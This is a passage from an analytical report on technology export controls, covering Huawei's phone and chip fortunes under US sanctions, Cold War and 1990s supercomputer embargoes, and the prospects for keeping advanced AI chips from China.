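After Huawei was placed on the Entity List, TSMC could still make its Kirin processors because they contained too little American content to be covered. In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap by applying the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed. Foreign factories had 120 days to deliver orders already in production, and TSMC's deliveries ended that September. Huawei could still have bought standard processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, so in August the department extended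 the rule to chips designed by other companies.

Licences then let some of the trade continue. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers. These allowed $61 billion in sales, though suppliers often sell much less than their licences permit. One licence let Qualcomm, the leading American designer of phone processors, sell Huawei only versions without 5G, the fastest mobile standard. Huawei's best phones therefore went back to 4G, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown by Ahmad and Wagner (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The department revoked Qualcomm's licence in May 2024, by which time Huawei had its own 5G processors again.

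### The fall

Huawei's phone sales did not fall at first when its new models lost Google's services. Market researchers put its shipments at about 206 million phones in 2018 and 240 million in 2019. Sales in China rose by a third, from about 105 million to 141 million, while sales abroad stayed at about 100 million. Huawei could keep selling older models that still had Google's services, which presumably limited the damage to sales. In the second quarter of 2020, Huawei shipped more phones than Samsung, at a time when the pandemic was hurting sales more outside China than inside it.

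The loss of TSMC did far more damage. Huawei had prepared by stockpiling, and its inventories had reached about 167 billion yuan by the end of 2019, roughly 70 percent more than a year earlier. But phone processors lose value quickly as rivals release better ones, and Huawei could not replenish its stock. TSMC delivered the last model it made for Huawei, the Kirin 9000, in 2020. Huawei rationed its supply for years, and in late 2023 it launched a laptop that still used a TSMC chip from that period.

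In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. By Huawei's account, Honor was shipping over 70 million phones a year. As a separate company it was not on the Entity List, so it could buy Qualcomm's 5G processors and use Google's services. The sale kept Honor in business but also made it a competitor to Huawei.

Huawei shipped about 189 million phones in 2020 and only about 35 million in 2021. Its sale of the Honor brand explains part of this drop. Excluding Honor's 70 million phones, Huawei shipped about 170 million in 2019, so shipments of the brand it kept fell by roughly four-fifths in two years. The world market grew in 2021, so the decline was specific to Huawei.

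Huawei's total revenue fell less, because the company also sells network equipment. It reached 891 billion yuan in 2020, according to Lim's *Huawei nears record revenue amid ongoing US export controls*, and dropped to about 637 billion in 2021. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved, from about 483 billion yuan to 243 billion.

### Chinese-made processors

In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without a launch event. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, was the first to use a Chinese process in the 7-nanometre class. SMIC calls this process N+2, and it is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7.

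SMIC had less reason than TSMC to obey the foreign direct product rule. TSMC depends on American equipment and customers, and would have risked losing both if it had kept supplying Huawei. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and had already lost much of its access to American technology. Washington could still tighten the controls on SMIC, but had less left to threaten it with.

Demand for the new phones was strong, and Huawei outsold every other brand in China in the first two weeks of 2024 (Gordon 2024, *Huawei shrugs off U.S. sanctions to take top place*). But Gordon also reports that Huawei was slowing phone production, because the facility that made its phone chips also made its Ascend AI chips, and too many of the chips it produced were faulty.

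Huawei's next processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, also used N+2. The Kirin 9030, released with the Mate 80 phones in November 2025, was the first made on SMIC's N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 denser than N+2 but significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

Ahmad and Wagner compared the 9030 with the Helio G99, a MediaTek processor for phones that cost about $100, because TSMC makes the G99 on N6, a refined 7-nanometre process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026), Tom's Hardware's account of the same teardown, gives densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 process and 107.7 million for N6. The processor in Huawei's most expensive phones therefore had roughly the same transistor density as one made for $100 phones.

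SMIC made the Kirin with repeated DUV exposures and no EUV machines. To save space, its engineers gave each transistor only two fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, and put the electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor. TSMC also uses two fins on N6, but it offers a three-fin version for circuits that must switch fast. Ahmad and Wagner found no three-fin version in the Kirin.

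These findings are more trustworthy than most claims about Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis competes with TechInsights and has publicly criticised it, yet both conclude that N+3 falls short of 5 nanometres. The Chinese government seems to dislike the teardowns. In October 2025 it put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list", according to ARY News' *Huawei Mate 80 series uses improved China-made chip*.

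### The stacked chip of 2026

Huawei launched its latest flagship phones, the Mate 90 series, on 1 October 2026. The most expensive models have a new processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which uses a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding. Huawei splits the circuits between two stacked pieces of silicon and bonds them, so signals travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across.

Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports what the technology channel Geekerwan found when a laboratory cut the chip open. The chip has two stacked pieces. The one that does most of the computing appears to be made on the N+3 process, and the other, which holds fast memory and connections, on the older N+2. In the main processor core, the memory sits directly beneath the circuits that use it. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes they used.

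Huawei claims large gains from this. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports the company's figures of 55 percent more transistors per unit of area and power savings of 41 to 66 percent, depending on the part of the chip. Reports of the density gain differ. According to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), the 55 percent figure comes from a paper by the head of Huawei's chip business, which gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the previous chip and 238 million for the new one. 张 (2026), in *华为发布Mate90系列手机，全系搭载旗舰韬芯片*, reports the same 238 million from the launch but puts the improvement at only 28 percent.

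Either way, Huawei seems to be counting the transistors in both layers and dividing by the area of one. Each layer measures about 121 square millimetres, so the chip uses about 241 square millimetres of silicon, against roughly 140 for the Kirin 9030. The new chip would have 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than Huawei claims for the Kirin 9030. Stacking can still make a phone faster and save power, but it uses more of SMIC's advanced production capacity, which Huawei is short of.

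Just before the launch, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told reporters that China's advanced chip capacity "remains very limited" and that the Ascend chips draw on it too, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Huawei's choice of chips for the Mate 90 line is consistent with a limited supply. 张 reports that the basic model has a Kirin 9030, a design Huawei introduced the year before, and that only the Pro Max has the stacked chip.

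### How far behind Apple

Apple is a good benchmark because it also designs its own processors and has TSMC make them on the newest process available. The table compares the best new Kirin with the best new iPhone processor in each year.

| Year | Huawei's processor | Huawei's process | Apple's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kirin 980 | TSMC, 7 nm | TSMC, 7 nm |
| 2020 | Kirin 9000 | TSMC, 5 nm | TSMC, 5 nm |
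| 2023 | Kirin 9000S | SMIC N+2, 7 nm class | TSMC, 3 nm |
| 2024 | Kirin 9020 | SMIC N+2, 7 nm class | TSMC, 3 nm |
| 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | SMIC N+3, between 7 and 5 nm | TSMC, 3 nm |

Before the sanctions, Huawei's phone chips had no manufacturing lag. In 2023 its phones returned to a class of process they had first used five years earlier. The Kirin 9030 chip of 2025 matched the density of TSMC's N6 process, which entered volume production in 2020, so the lag was still about five years.

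The lag in performance is shorter. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 Pro level with the best Android phones of three years before. Its graphics processor is slightly faster than that of the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, a Qualcomm chip from 2022. Huawei had used a 4G version of that chip in its Mate 50, so its own graphics took three years to overtake what it had bought under licence.

Efficiency is worse. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt, which makes it about 5.4 times as efficient. (This compares Huawei's sprinter with Apple's long-distance runner, and any core is less efficient when it runs fast. But Apple's fast core from 2020 also beat Huawei's by 57 percent at a similar 4.5 watts.)

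The sanctions may not account for all of this. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the older process and Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind the newest. HiSilicon might have fallen behind Apple in design even with TSMC's best process, but without the sanctions Huawei could also have bought Qualcomm's 5G processors.

The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's stacked chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is about three years behind Apple, compared with about four for its predecessor, 凤凰网 reports. If that is right, Huawei gained a year on Apple in one generation, but it can move from one layer to two only once. Bernstein also warns that faulty chips and heat remain problems for mass production.

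### First in China, nearly absent abroad

Huawei regained first place in China's smartphone market in 2025, its first full-year lead since 2020. It shipped 46.7 million phones, compared with Apple's 46.2 million, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Regains Top Spot in China Smartphone Market Amid Market Challenges*. Huawei took the lead even though its shipments fell from 47.6 million in 2024.

Huawei's growth in 2026 is more impressive. A worldwide shortage of memory chips drove up prices, and most Chinese brands passed the cost on to buyers. Huawei and Apple held their prices steady in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China’s Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026), and Huawei's share of the Chinese market reached 22.6 percent. In the third quarter, Huawei's shipments grew by 17.3 percent while the market shrank by 15.4 percent, and its share was 21.1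 percent, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). It shipped about 12.2 million phones that quarter, according to 金融界's *2026年三季度国内手机出货量同比下滑15.4%，华为成前六大厂商中唯一正增长品牌* (2026).

Huawei had only 5 to 8 percent of the world market in the same quarter. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* gives estimates by the research firm Omdia, which put worldwide shipments at 254.7 million phones. Huawei was not among the five largest companies, and the fifth, vivo, shipped 19.3 million. Huawei must therefore have shipped between 12.2 million, its sales in China alone, and 19.3 million.

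The same figures put a ceiling on its sales abroad. Huawei can have shipped at most 7.1 million phones outside China, where all companies together shipped about 195 million. The table sets these shares beside those of 2019, the last full year in which TSMC made Huawei's processors. (The 2026 figures combine IDC's count for Huawei in China with Omdia's for the world, so they are approximate.)

| Huawei's share of phones shipped | 2019, including Honor | Third quarter of 2026 |
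|---|---|---|
| In China | 38% | 21% |
| Worldwide | 18% | 5–8% |
| Outside China | About 10% | Under 4% |

The lasting loss to Huawei's phone business is abroad. Its fall in China is largely a result of selling Honor, which had 13 percent of the Chinese market in the third quarter of 2026. The two brands together had 34 percent, nearly as much as when Huawei owned both.

Better processors alone would not reverse it, because the phones still lack Google's services. Huawei's answer is HarmonyOS, an operating system it announced in August 2019, three months after the Entity List decision. Early versions for phones could still run Android apps, but HarmonyOS 5, released in 2024, could not. In February 2026, Lim reports, more than 40 million devices were running HarmonyOS 5 or 6, with over 75,000 apps and services available. By October, according to 张, versions 6 and 7 were on more than 90 million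 devices. Huawei now says the system has over 450,000 apps and services. A sixfold increase in eight months suggests that the company has changed what it counts, but the growth in devices is probably real.

HarmonyOS works well as a substitute in China, where Huawei has enough customers to make a new version of an app worthwhile. Huawei has very few customers in Brazil or Germany, so developers there have no reason to write one, and without the apps few people will buy the phone.

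### What Huawei would be without the sanctions

The sanctions seem to have set Huawei back. It lost most of its foreign customers and fell from level with Apple to five years behind in chipmaking, and it is hard to think of another cause. The slump in phone sales can't explain these losses, since it came years after Huawei's collapse. Many people still conclude that the sanctions failed, because Huawei again leads the Chinese market with its own processors and operating system. Its revenue passed 880 billion yuan in 2025, almost as much as in 2020.

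The return of Huawei's revenue to its 2020 level is also poor evidence that the sanctions failed, because sales might have grown without them. Sales had grown by 19 percent in 2019. Even at an assumed 5 percent a year after 2020, they would have reached about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025, almost 30 percent more than Huawei reported.

The claim holds if the aim was to destroy the company or to keep it from ever making an advanced phone again. But Washington's stated concern was Huawei's equipment in other countries' 5G networks, and phone sales are weak evidence of whether the sanctions addressed that concern.

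The evidence is much stronger that the sanctions drove Huawei out of the world phone market and still keep it out. For that to be true, Huawei would have to be selling large numbers of phones abroad today if it weren't sanctioned. Xiaomi, a Chinese rival that can use both Google's services and Qualcomm's processors, gives some idea of how many. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped 30.7 million phones worldwide, about 8 million of them in China. The remaining total of nearly 23 million is more than three times Huawei's maximum. In 2019 Huawei had sold somewhat more phones abroad than Xiaomi.

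Huawei's foreign sales were still growing in 2018 and early 2019, when several governments were already widely accusing it of helping Chinese spies, so the accusations alone probably don't explain why foreign buyers later turned away. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, took over much of Huawei's foreign business, so the sanctions weakened Huawei abroad far more than they weakened China's phone industry.

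A third view accepts the damage but holds that the sanctions later strengthened a Chinese supply chain. Without them, on this view, Huawei would still be buying from TSMC and using Google's Android, and Chinese suppliers would be weaker for lack of its orders. The part about Huawei is almost certainly right, because no phone maker with its access to TSMC's newest processes would have chosen one five years older. Ahmad and Wagner note that before the rules changed, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and among the first for the next one. It provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

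It is less certain that SMIC would be weaker without the sanctions. SMIC was shipping its first 7-nanometre chips by 2022, a year before the Mate 60 Pro, and had wanted EUV machines since at least 2018, so it would have kept trying to advance with or without Huawei. But those early chips were for mining cryptocurrency and were much simpler than a phone processor. Huawei then placed large orders for complicated chips, at a cost that a customer with other suppliers to choose from would have refused. Chipmakers learn largely by producing in volume, so the sanctions probably sped SMIC up, but nobody knows by how many years.

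HarmonyOS is stronger evidence that the sanctions led to a substitute. Huawei had reportedly worked on its own operating system before 2019 as a precaution, but it had little reason to ask customers to give up Android apps while Google still supplied Huawei.

The new supply chain is still partly foreign. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the Mate 80 phones they opened, and it did not come from the 2020 stockpile, because that type entered volume production only in 2022. Some of the phones with more memory had chips from CXMT, a Chinese maker. Yu acknowledged that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV machines, and the best of those come from the Netherlands. Counterpoint Research credits Huawei's local suppliers with protecting it from the memory shortage, but the protection can't have been complete, since Yu says that higher memory prices have added an average of $200 to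 the cost of each phone. The top Mate 90 with 512 gigabytes of storage also costs 2,000 yuan more than its predecessor.

The sanctions may have both done lasting harm to Huawei's phone business and helped SMIC. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes can also produce AI chips, so whether the sanctions benefited the United States on balance depends more on what else SMIC makes than on phones.

### Why phones are an easier case than AI chips

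Huawei's recovery in phones is weaker evidence about AI chips than it may seem, mainly because a phone processor is small. Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon disc, and one in the wrong place can ruin a chip. If a process leaves D defects per square centimetre, a simple estimate of the share of chips of area A that escape them all is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Suppose D is 0.3. A phone processor of 1.4 square centimetres, about the size of the Kirin 9030, then has a yield of 66 percent, while an AI chip of 7 square centimetres has a yield of 12 percent. A standard disc has room for roughly 500 of the phone chips or 100 of the AI chips, so it produces about 330 good phone chips or 12 good AI chips. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore waste too much of each disc to be practical for AI chips. The value of D here is only an illustration, and designers can reduce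 the loss by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones.

Phone buyers are also more tolerant of a weak chip than AI companies are. Someone who likes Huawei's cameras, or wants to support a Chinese company, may not notice that the processor is only as fast as a rival's from three years ago. Huawei can make up for some of the inefficiency with a large battery. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) describes one of 6,000 milliamp-hours. The processor is also only one of many parts in a phone that sells for up to 9,999 yuan, so Huawei can absorb a high cost per chip. A company training an AI model runs thousands of chips day and night, so any weakness in speed or efficiency is multiplied across all of them.

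In one respect, Huawei can sell AI chips under sanctions more easily than phones. Its phones failed abroad largely because foreign customers wanted Google's apps, which no Chinese factory could supply. Chinese AI developers don't need those apps, and although they do need software that runs well on Huawei's chips, they can write some of it themselves. The Chinese government can also push them to buy Chinese chips, while nobody can put that kind of pressure on foreign phone buyers.

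## Conditions under which denial has worked

The embargoes on Soviet computers, satellites for China and Huawei's phones had very different results, each with its own explanation. To apply those explanations to a new case, you have to turn them into checkable conditions. Six conditions come up repeatedly, and each is listed below with an observation that would show it was absent.

1. Few suppliers make the item, and they act together. This is false if a buyer whom one supplier refuses can get the same item from another, in the quantity it wants.
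2. Nothing else does the job well enough. This is false if the target does the same work with a different product, foreign or homemade, at a cost it will accept.
3. Leakage is small compared with the quantity the target needs. This is false if smuggled, stolen and resold units cover most of that need.
4. The technology advances at least as fast as the target can copy it. This is false if the target's lag gets shorter from one generation to the next.
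5. The target is bad at absorption. This is false if its factories, given the same equipment as the seller's, produce about as much usable output.
6. The embargo has a narrow aim and keeps to it. This is false if the list grows to cover goods with no clear link to the aim, or if the members stop agreeing on what the aim is.

An embargo "works" here if it reduces the target's capability, whatever it costs the seller.

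The condition about suppliers requires both that other supplier countries restrict sales and that little leaks through. A government that controls only its own companies may achieve neither. Galeev and Sastry quote Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, who compared controls by one country alone to "damming half the river". How much leakage matters depends on what the buyer wants the chips for, since a hundred smuggled chips are more than enough to copy but would barely help fill a computing centre.

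*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, set out three premises for controlling fast computers: important military problems must require such computers, hostile countries must have the scientists and armed forces to make use of them, and the computers must have features that make control possible. The second premise is compatible with the idea that denial works best against a country that is bad at absorption, or learning to build the technology it imports, because the premise is only about using a computer. The Soviet Union could have used a Cyber 76 long before it could build one.

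### The cases against the conditions

CoCom's computer controls need two columns, because supercomputers and personal computers turned out so differently.

| Condition | CoCom: supercomputers | CoCom: personal computers | Satellites for China | Huawei's phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers, acting together | Yes | No, shops sold them | No, Europe sold to China | Yes, for the newest chips and Google's services |
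| No adequate substitute | Yes | Partly | No | Yes abroad, less so in China since 2023 |
| Small leakage | Yes | Probably not | Mostly | Yes, once stockpiles ran down |
| Frontier keeps its distance | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, so far |
| Weak absorption | Yes | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Narrow and steady aim | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Effect on the target | Serious shortage of computing power | Scarcity at most | Little loss of satellites, some loss of launch business | Foreign market lost, chips about five years behind |

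A target's weak ability to absorb technology does not distinguish the cases where denial worked better from those where it worked worse. The Soviet Union was bad at absorbing both kinds of computer, yet CoCom could keep only one kind out. Huawei was very good at absorbing technology, and the sanctions still did it lasting harm. Absorption may affect how long the harm lasts, since Huawei was selling phones with Chinese 7-nanometre chips three years after it lost TSMC, while the Soviet Union never caught up in mainframes. But these two cases also differ in country, decade and product.

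The number of suppliers and the availability of substitutes correlate much better with the outcomes. Denial hurt the target when a few cooperating companies controlled something that nobody else could replace, but mostly didn't when another seller existed.

With so few columns, that pattern could be luck. Two comparisons inside the cases are more convincing, because more of the background stays the same. Supercomputers and personal computers went to the same country, under the same alliance, in the same years. What differed was the number of sellers and how easily they could keep track of the machines. The other comparison is between Huawei's sales at home and abroad. The company, the sanctions and the processors were the same, but Chinese buyers could manage without Google's services and foreign buyers could not. Huawei recovered in China and stayed weak abroad. (Chinese buyers may also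 have wanted to support a Chinese company, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Few suppliers, a lack of substitutes and low leakage always occurred together in these embargoes, so nobody can tell which mattered most. A product that only two companies can make is usually also hard to replace and easy to track.

These cases also cannot show how much it helps to control fewer items. Levin and colleagues argue that short lists are easier to enforce and keep up to date, which is plausible. Galeev and Sastry report that CoCom's early lists included even typewriters. The satellite rule also covered harmless parts, but a narrower rule would not have stopped Europe from selling satellites to China.

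### When a government can control a computer

Computer exports after the Cold War provide another test. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, had agreed to coordinate their sales. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, without running any programs.

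Ordinary products soon passed the limit. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's new workstations exceeded it. The two governments raised it to 1,500 MTOPS, but ordinary products were bound to pass the new limit too.

Goodman and colleagues asked which computers a government could control. A maker can keep track of a machine that fills a room, needs special cooling and goes straight from the factory to one of a few dozen customers. It loses track when dealers handle the sales, a second-hand market appears, or there are too many units. Companies' estimates of "too many" ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Machines that cost under half a million dollars are also harder to control, because many university departments can afford them.

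Buyers could also upgrade some machines after the sale. A buyer could get a small multiprocessor computer, well under the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then switch it off and add enough processor boards to turn it into a machine that should have needed a licence. Goodman and colleagues judged that computers of this type became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

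This gave them a floor for any sensible limit, which in mid-1995 they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, about three times the limit then in force. The ceiling came from the military work that a limit was supposed to prevent. One group of weapons research programs needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, needed about 10,000. A limit above the floor but below what those groups needed could still do some good.

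But Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to rise to about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, by which time it would have overtaken both groups. More demanding uses would appear above it, so there would still be something to control, but the older uses would fall below it one after another. The computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was already below the floor.

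Fast progress at the frontier helps an embargo when the target has to keep up with the leader, as Huawei does with Apple. It undermines an embargo when the target has a fixed calculation to finish. The embargo can then only delay the target, because the calculation never gets harder, better algorithms may make it easier, and every year a cheaper computer can do it.

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy Clinton announced in October 1995. The policy let civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the limit for these countries reached 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in 2002. It had been 195 about ten years earlier, so it doubled roughly every year. CoCom's main limit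 rose by only half between 1974 and 1985, so officials had become quicker at revising the limits.

Some evasions were caught. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licence, and Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre after two years of negotiation. A Chinese military research institute in Changsha got a Sun computer through a distributor in Hong Kong, and the computer went back to the United States the same year.

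Clusters were a much bigger problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers linked by a network and special software so that they can share one large job. Each computer can be exported without a licence. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, says that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit Clinton had just set. One cluster was in a research centre in India. GAO called the control system ineffective, and the government and industry experts it consulted agreed that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure of computer performance.

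GAO was right that the limit could no longer cap a country's total computing power. But comparing 70,000 with 28,000 overstates what the clusters could do. Goodman and colleagues had found that the networks in clusters were 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside an integrated machine. This hardly matters when the calculations are separate, as in tracing rays of light in an image, but it matters a lot in weather forecasting, where the processors must keep exchanging data. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. So the ban on large integrated machines probably still withheld something of value, though less each year. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 follow-up to the first study, similarly found the controls "still viable, although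 much weaker than in the past".

Cooperation among suppliers weakened in the same years. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, gave members no veto over each other's exports, so one member could sell what another had refused to sell. But a stricter alliance would not have kept the MTOPS limit effective, because buyers could get personal computers without any member breaking ranks.

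### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

In April 2015 the United States tried a narrower restriction, cutting off several Chinese supercomputing centres from high-end processors such as Intel's Xeon Phi, according to *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman 2016). China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ran on Intel chips and was due to be upgraded with newer ones.

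In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran the standard ranking test at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed, using only Chinese processors. The ban appeared to have backfired. Jack Dongarra, an editor of the ranking, encouraged that reading when he told SC16 (2016), a conference blog, that China had "invested heavily" after the ban and was replacing Intel's chips with its own designs.

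The dates rule this out for TaihuLight. Researchers in Wuxi, where the machine stands, submitted a paper on a new processor design in November 2013 and revised it in October 2014. Their paper, *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015), describes a working prototype with 4 management cores and 256 computing cores. They built it from reprogrammable chips, which engineers use to test a processor before manufacturing it. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes the same number of each type of core in TaihuLight's SW26010 processor, arranged in the same eight-by-eight grids. Even if the researchers added the prototype only when they revised the paper, it existed six months before the ban.

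Other evidence also suggests that the ban did not affect TaihuLight's timing. Fu and colleagues write that programmers started work on a pilot system around the middle of 2015, and designing and manufacturing a new processor takes longer than two or three months. The SW26010 also developed from an earlier chip, the Shenwei 1600 (Hu, Ke and colleagues, *Shenwei-26010*, 2021), which a Chinese supercomputer was already using in 2011. Feldman, too, thought the ban had probably not affected the timing.

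Older restrictions might still have encouraged the Shenwei line. Lewis argues that the MTOPS limits inspired China to invest more in its own chips. Goodman and colleagues give this some support. They reported in 1995 that China could not build competitive supercomputers or import the ones it needed. But Chinese engineers had started work on an equivalent of the American Cray-1 in 1978, and a government with those ambitions may have made the investment even without the limits.

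India is a clearer example of restrictions that produced a substitute. In 1986 its weather bureau received an American Cray, with safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Goodman and colleagues report that Indian engineers, unhappy with such conditions and with the price of foreign machines, decided to build their own. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which reached supercomputer speeds by combining 64 processors. India still depended on Western chips for the machine, but anybody could buy them.

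The 2015 ban delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade and led to a Chinese substitute for Intel's chips, though people usually cite the wrong machine, TaihuLight, as evidence of these effects. The upgraded Tianhe-2 still wasn't ready in June 2016, and Feldman thought Intel's chips would probably have brought it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Its designers eventually used a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix 2000, and *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* attributes that choice directly to the loss of the Intel parts.

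How well TaihuLight worked as a substitute depended on the job. On HPCG, a test that requires moving a lot of data through memory, it reached 0.371 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak. The older Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips, reached about 0.6 petaflops, or 1.1 percent of its 55-petaflop peak. But TaihuLight could do useful scientific work, and two simulations ran on it at 30 to 40 petaflops. China later built a machine roughly ten times as fast on old 14-nanometre technology, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. A government that wants a single top supercomputer can therefore build it from many mediocre chips if it accepts the expense.

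### What a handful of cases can show

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. The table covers four cases, and the later supercomputer controls add two more. That is too few to separate the effects of the six conditions, however carefully we read the cases. The outcomes are also measured in different units, since one is a shortage of computing power and another is a share of the phone market.

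People also choose cases that suit their arguments. Lewis describes six failures and names only one success, while Galeev and Sastry concentrate on CoCom and reach a more favorable verdict. If 30 of 40 embargoes had worked, a critic could still list the ten that failed. That list might be accurate and show how embargoes fail, but it would not show how often they do.

Secrecy also distorts the sample of known cases. When a refused licence keeps a country from designing a missile, historians have no missile to study, and the officials who know what the country wanted may not be free to say. Failures tend to produce trials and headlines, but some stay hidden. Toshiba's propeller machines ran in Leningrad for more than a year before a dismissed manager wrote to CoCom. Goodman and colleagues considered Cold War controls on supercomputers "effective beyond reasonable expectations", partly because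 they knew of few successful covert purchases. The small number of known purchases is reasonable evidence of success for a machine whose maker knew every customer, but it would be poor evidence for chips.

The historical record therefore can't give a reliable probability that an embargo will work. Suppose every embargo either worked or failed, and three out of five picked at random had worked. A statistician who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would be 95 percent confident that the true rate lay between 22 and 88 percent. Even that range is too precise for the real cases, because they are not a random sample and most of them partly worked.

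The cases are most useful for revealing mechanisms, because you can often follow a mechanism step by step in a single case. For example, Telesat's chief executive explained why the company had trouble buying American satellites, and GAO described how people built a cluster. If you know the mechanism, you also know what to watch for. An embargo is probably in trouble if foreign companies start advertising products free of the embargoing country's parts, if ordinary shops sell products close to the legal limit, or if users learn to combine many permitted machines into one that would be forbidden. A lag that shrinks from one generation to the next is another warning sign, but not a reliable one. The Soviet lag in microelectronics roughly halved in the decade before the mid-1980s, but the Soviet Union never caught up.

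## Whether suppliers can keep AI chips from China

CoCom could keep supercomputers from the Soviet Union because one or two companies made them and knew every buyer. The best AI chips also come from very few companies, but those companies sell them in far larger numbers and often don't know where they end up.

### A few makers and thousands of buyers

Leading AI chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and on the three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the controls will work for long, but they agree that this concentration of suppliers favours an embargo, as it did under CoCom.

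In one way the chip industry is even easier to control. American and Japanese supercomputers were alternatives to each other, so both countries had to refuse to sell. The stages of making an AI chip depend on one another, so a single government can sometimes block the whole process. The Netherlands, for example, can keep EUV machines out of China whatever Japan does. This advantage is smaller where several companies compete at the same stage, as in memory, where all three makers have to refuse. It also applies only to chips that China tries to make, because anyone who has bought a finished Nvidia chip can resell it.

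Finished chips are much harder to track than supercomputers were. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, which would be 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. That is far more than the numbers at which Goodman and colleagues thought a maker loses track of its machines.

A data centre is more like an old supercomputer than a single chip is. It fills a building, needs a lot of power and cooling, and has an operator whom officials can question. Controls on data centres may therefore be easier to enforce than controls on individual chips, at least in countries that let inspectors in.

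### What the allies restrict

Lind and Mastanduno describe how far the main supplier countries had gone by mid-2025.

| Supplier | What it had done | Where it differed from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Withheld EUV machines and restricted some other tools | Declined to intervene when ASML filled Chinese orders for DUV machines |
| Japan | Restricted chipmaking tools | Avoided naming China and resisted controls on chemicals |
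| South Korea | Its companies cut exports of advanced chips to follow American rules | Passed no chip controls of its own |
| Taiwan | TSMC followed American rules | Worried about antagonising China |

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why cooperation is harder now than it was under CoCom. First, today's allies do not share a threat, as CoCom's members did. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington, but South Korea and Taiwan fear being dragged into a war between the United States and China. The Netherlands is far from China, and European governments worry about China mainly because it supports Russia.

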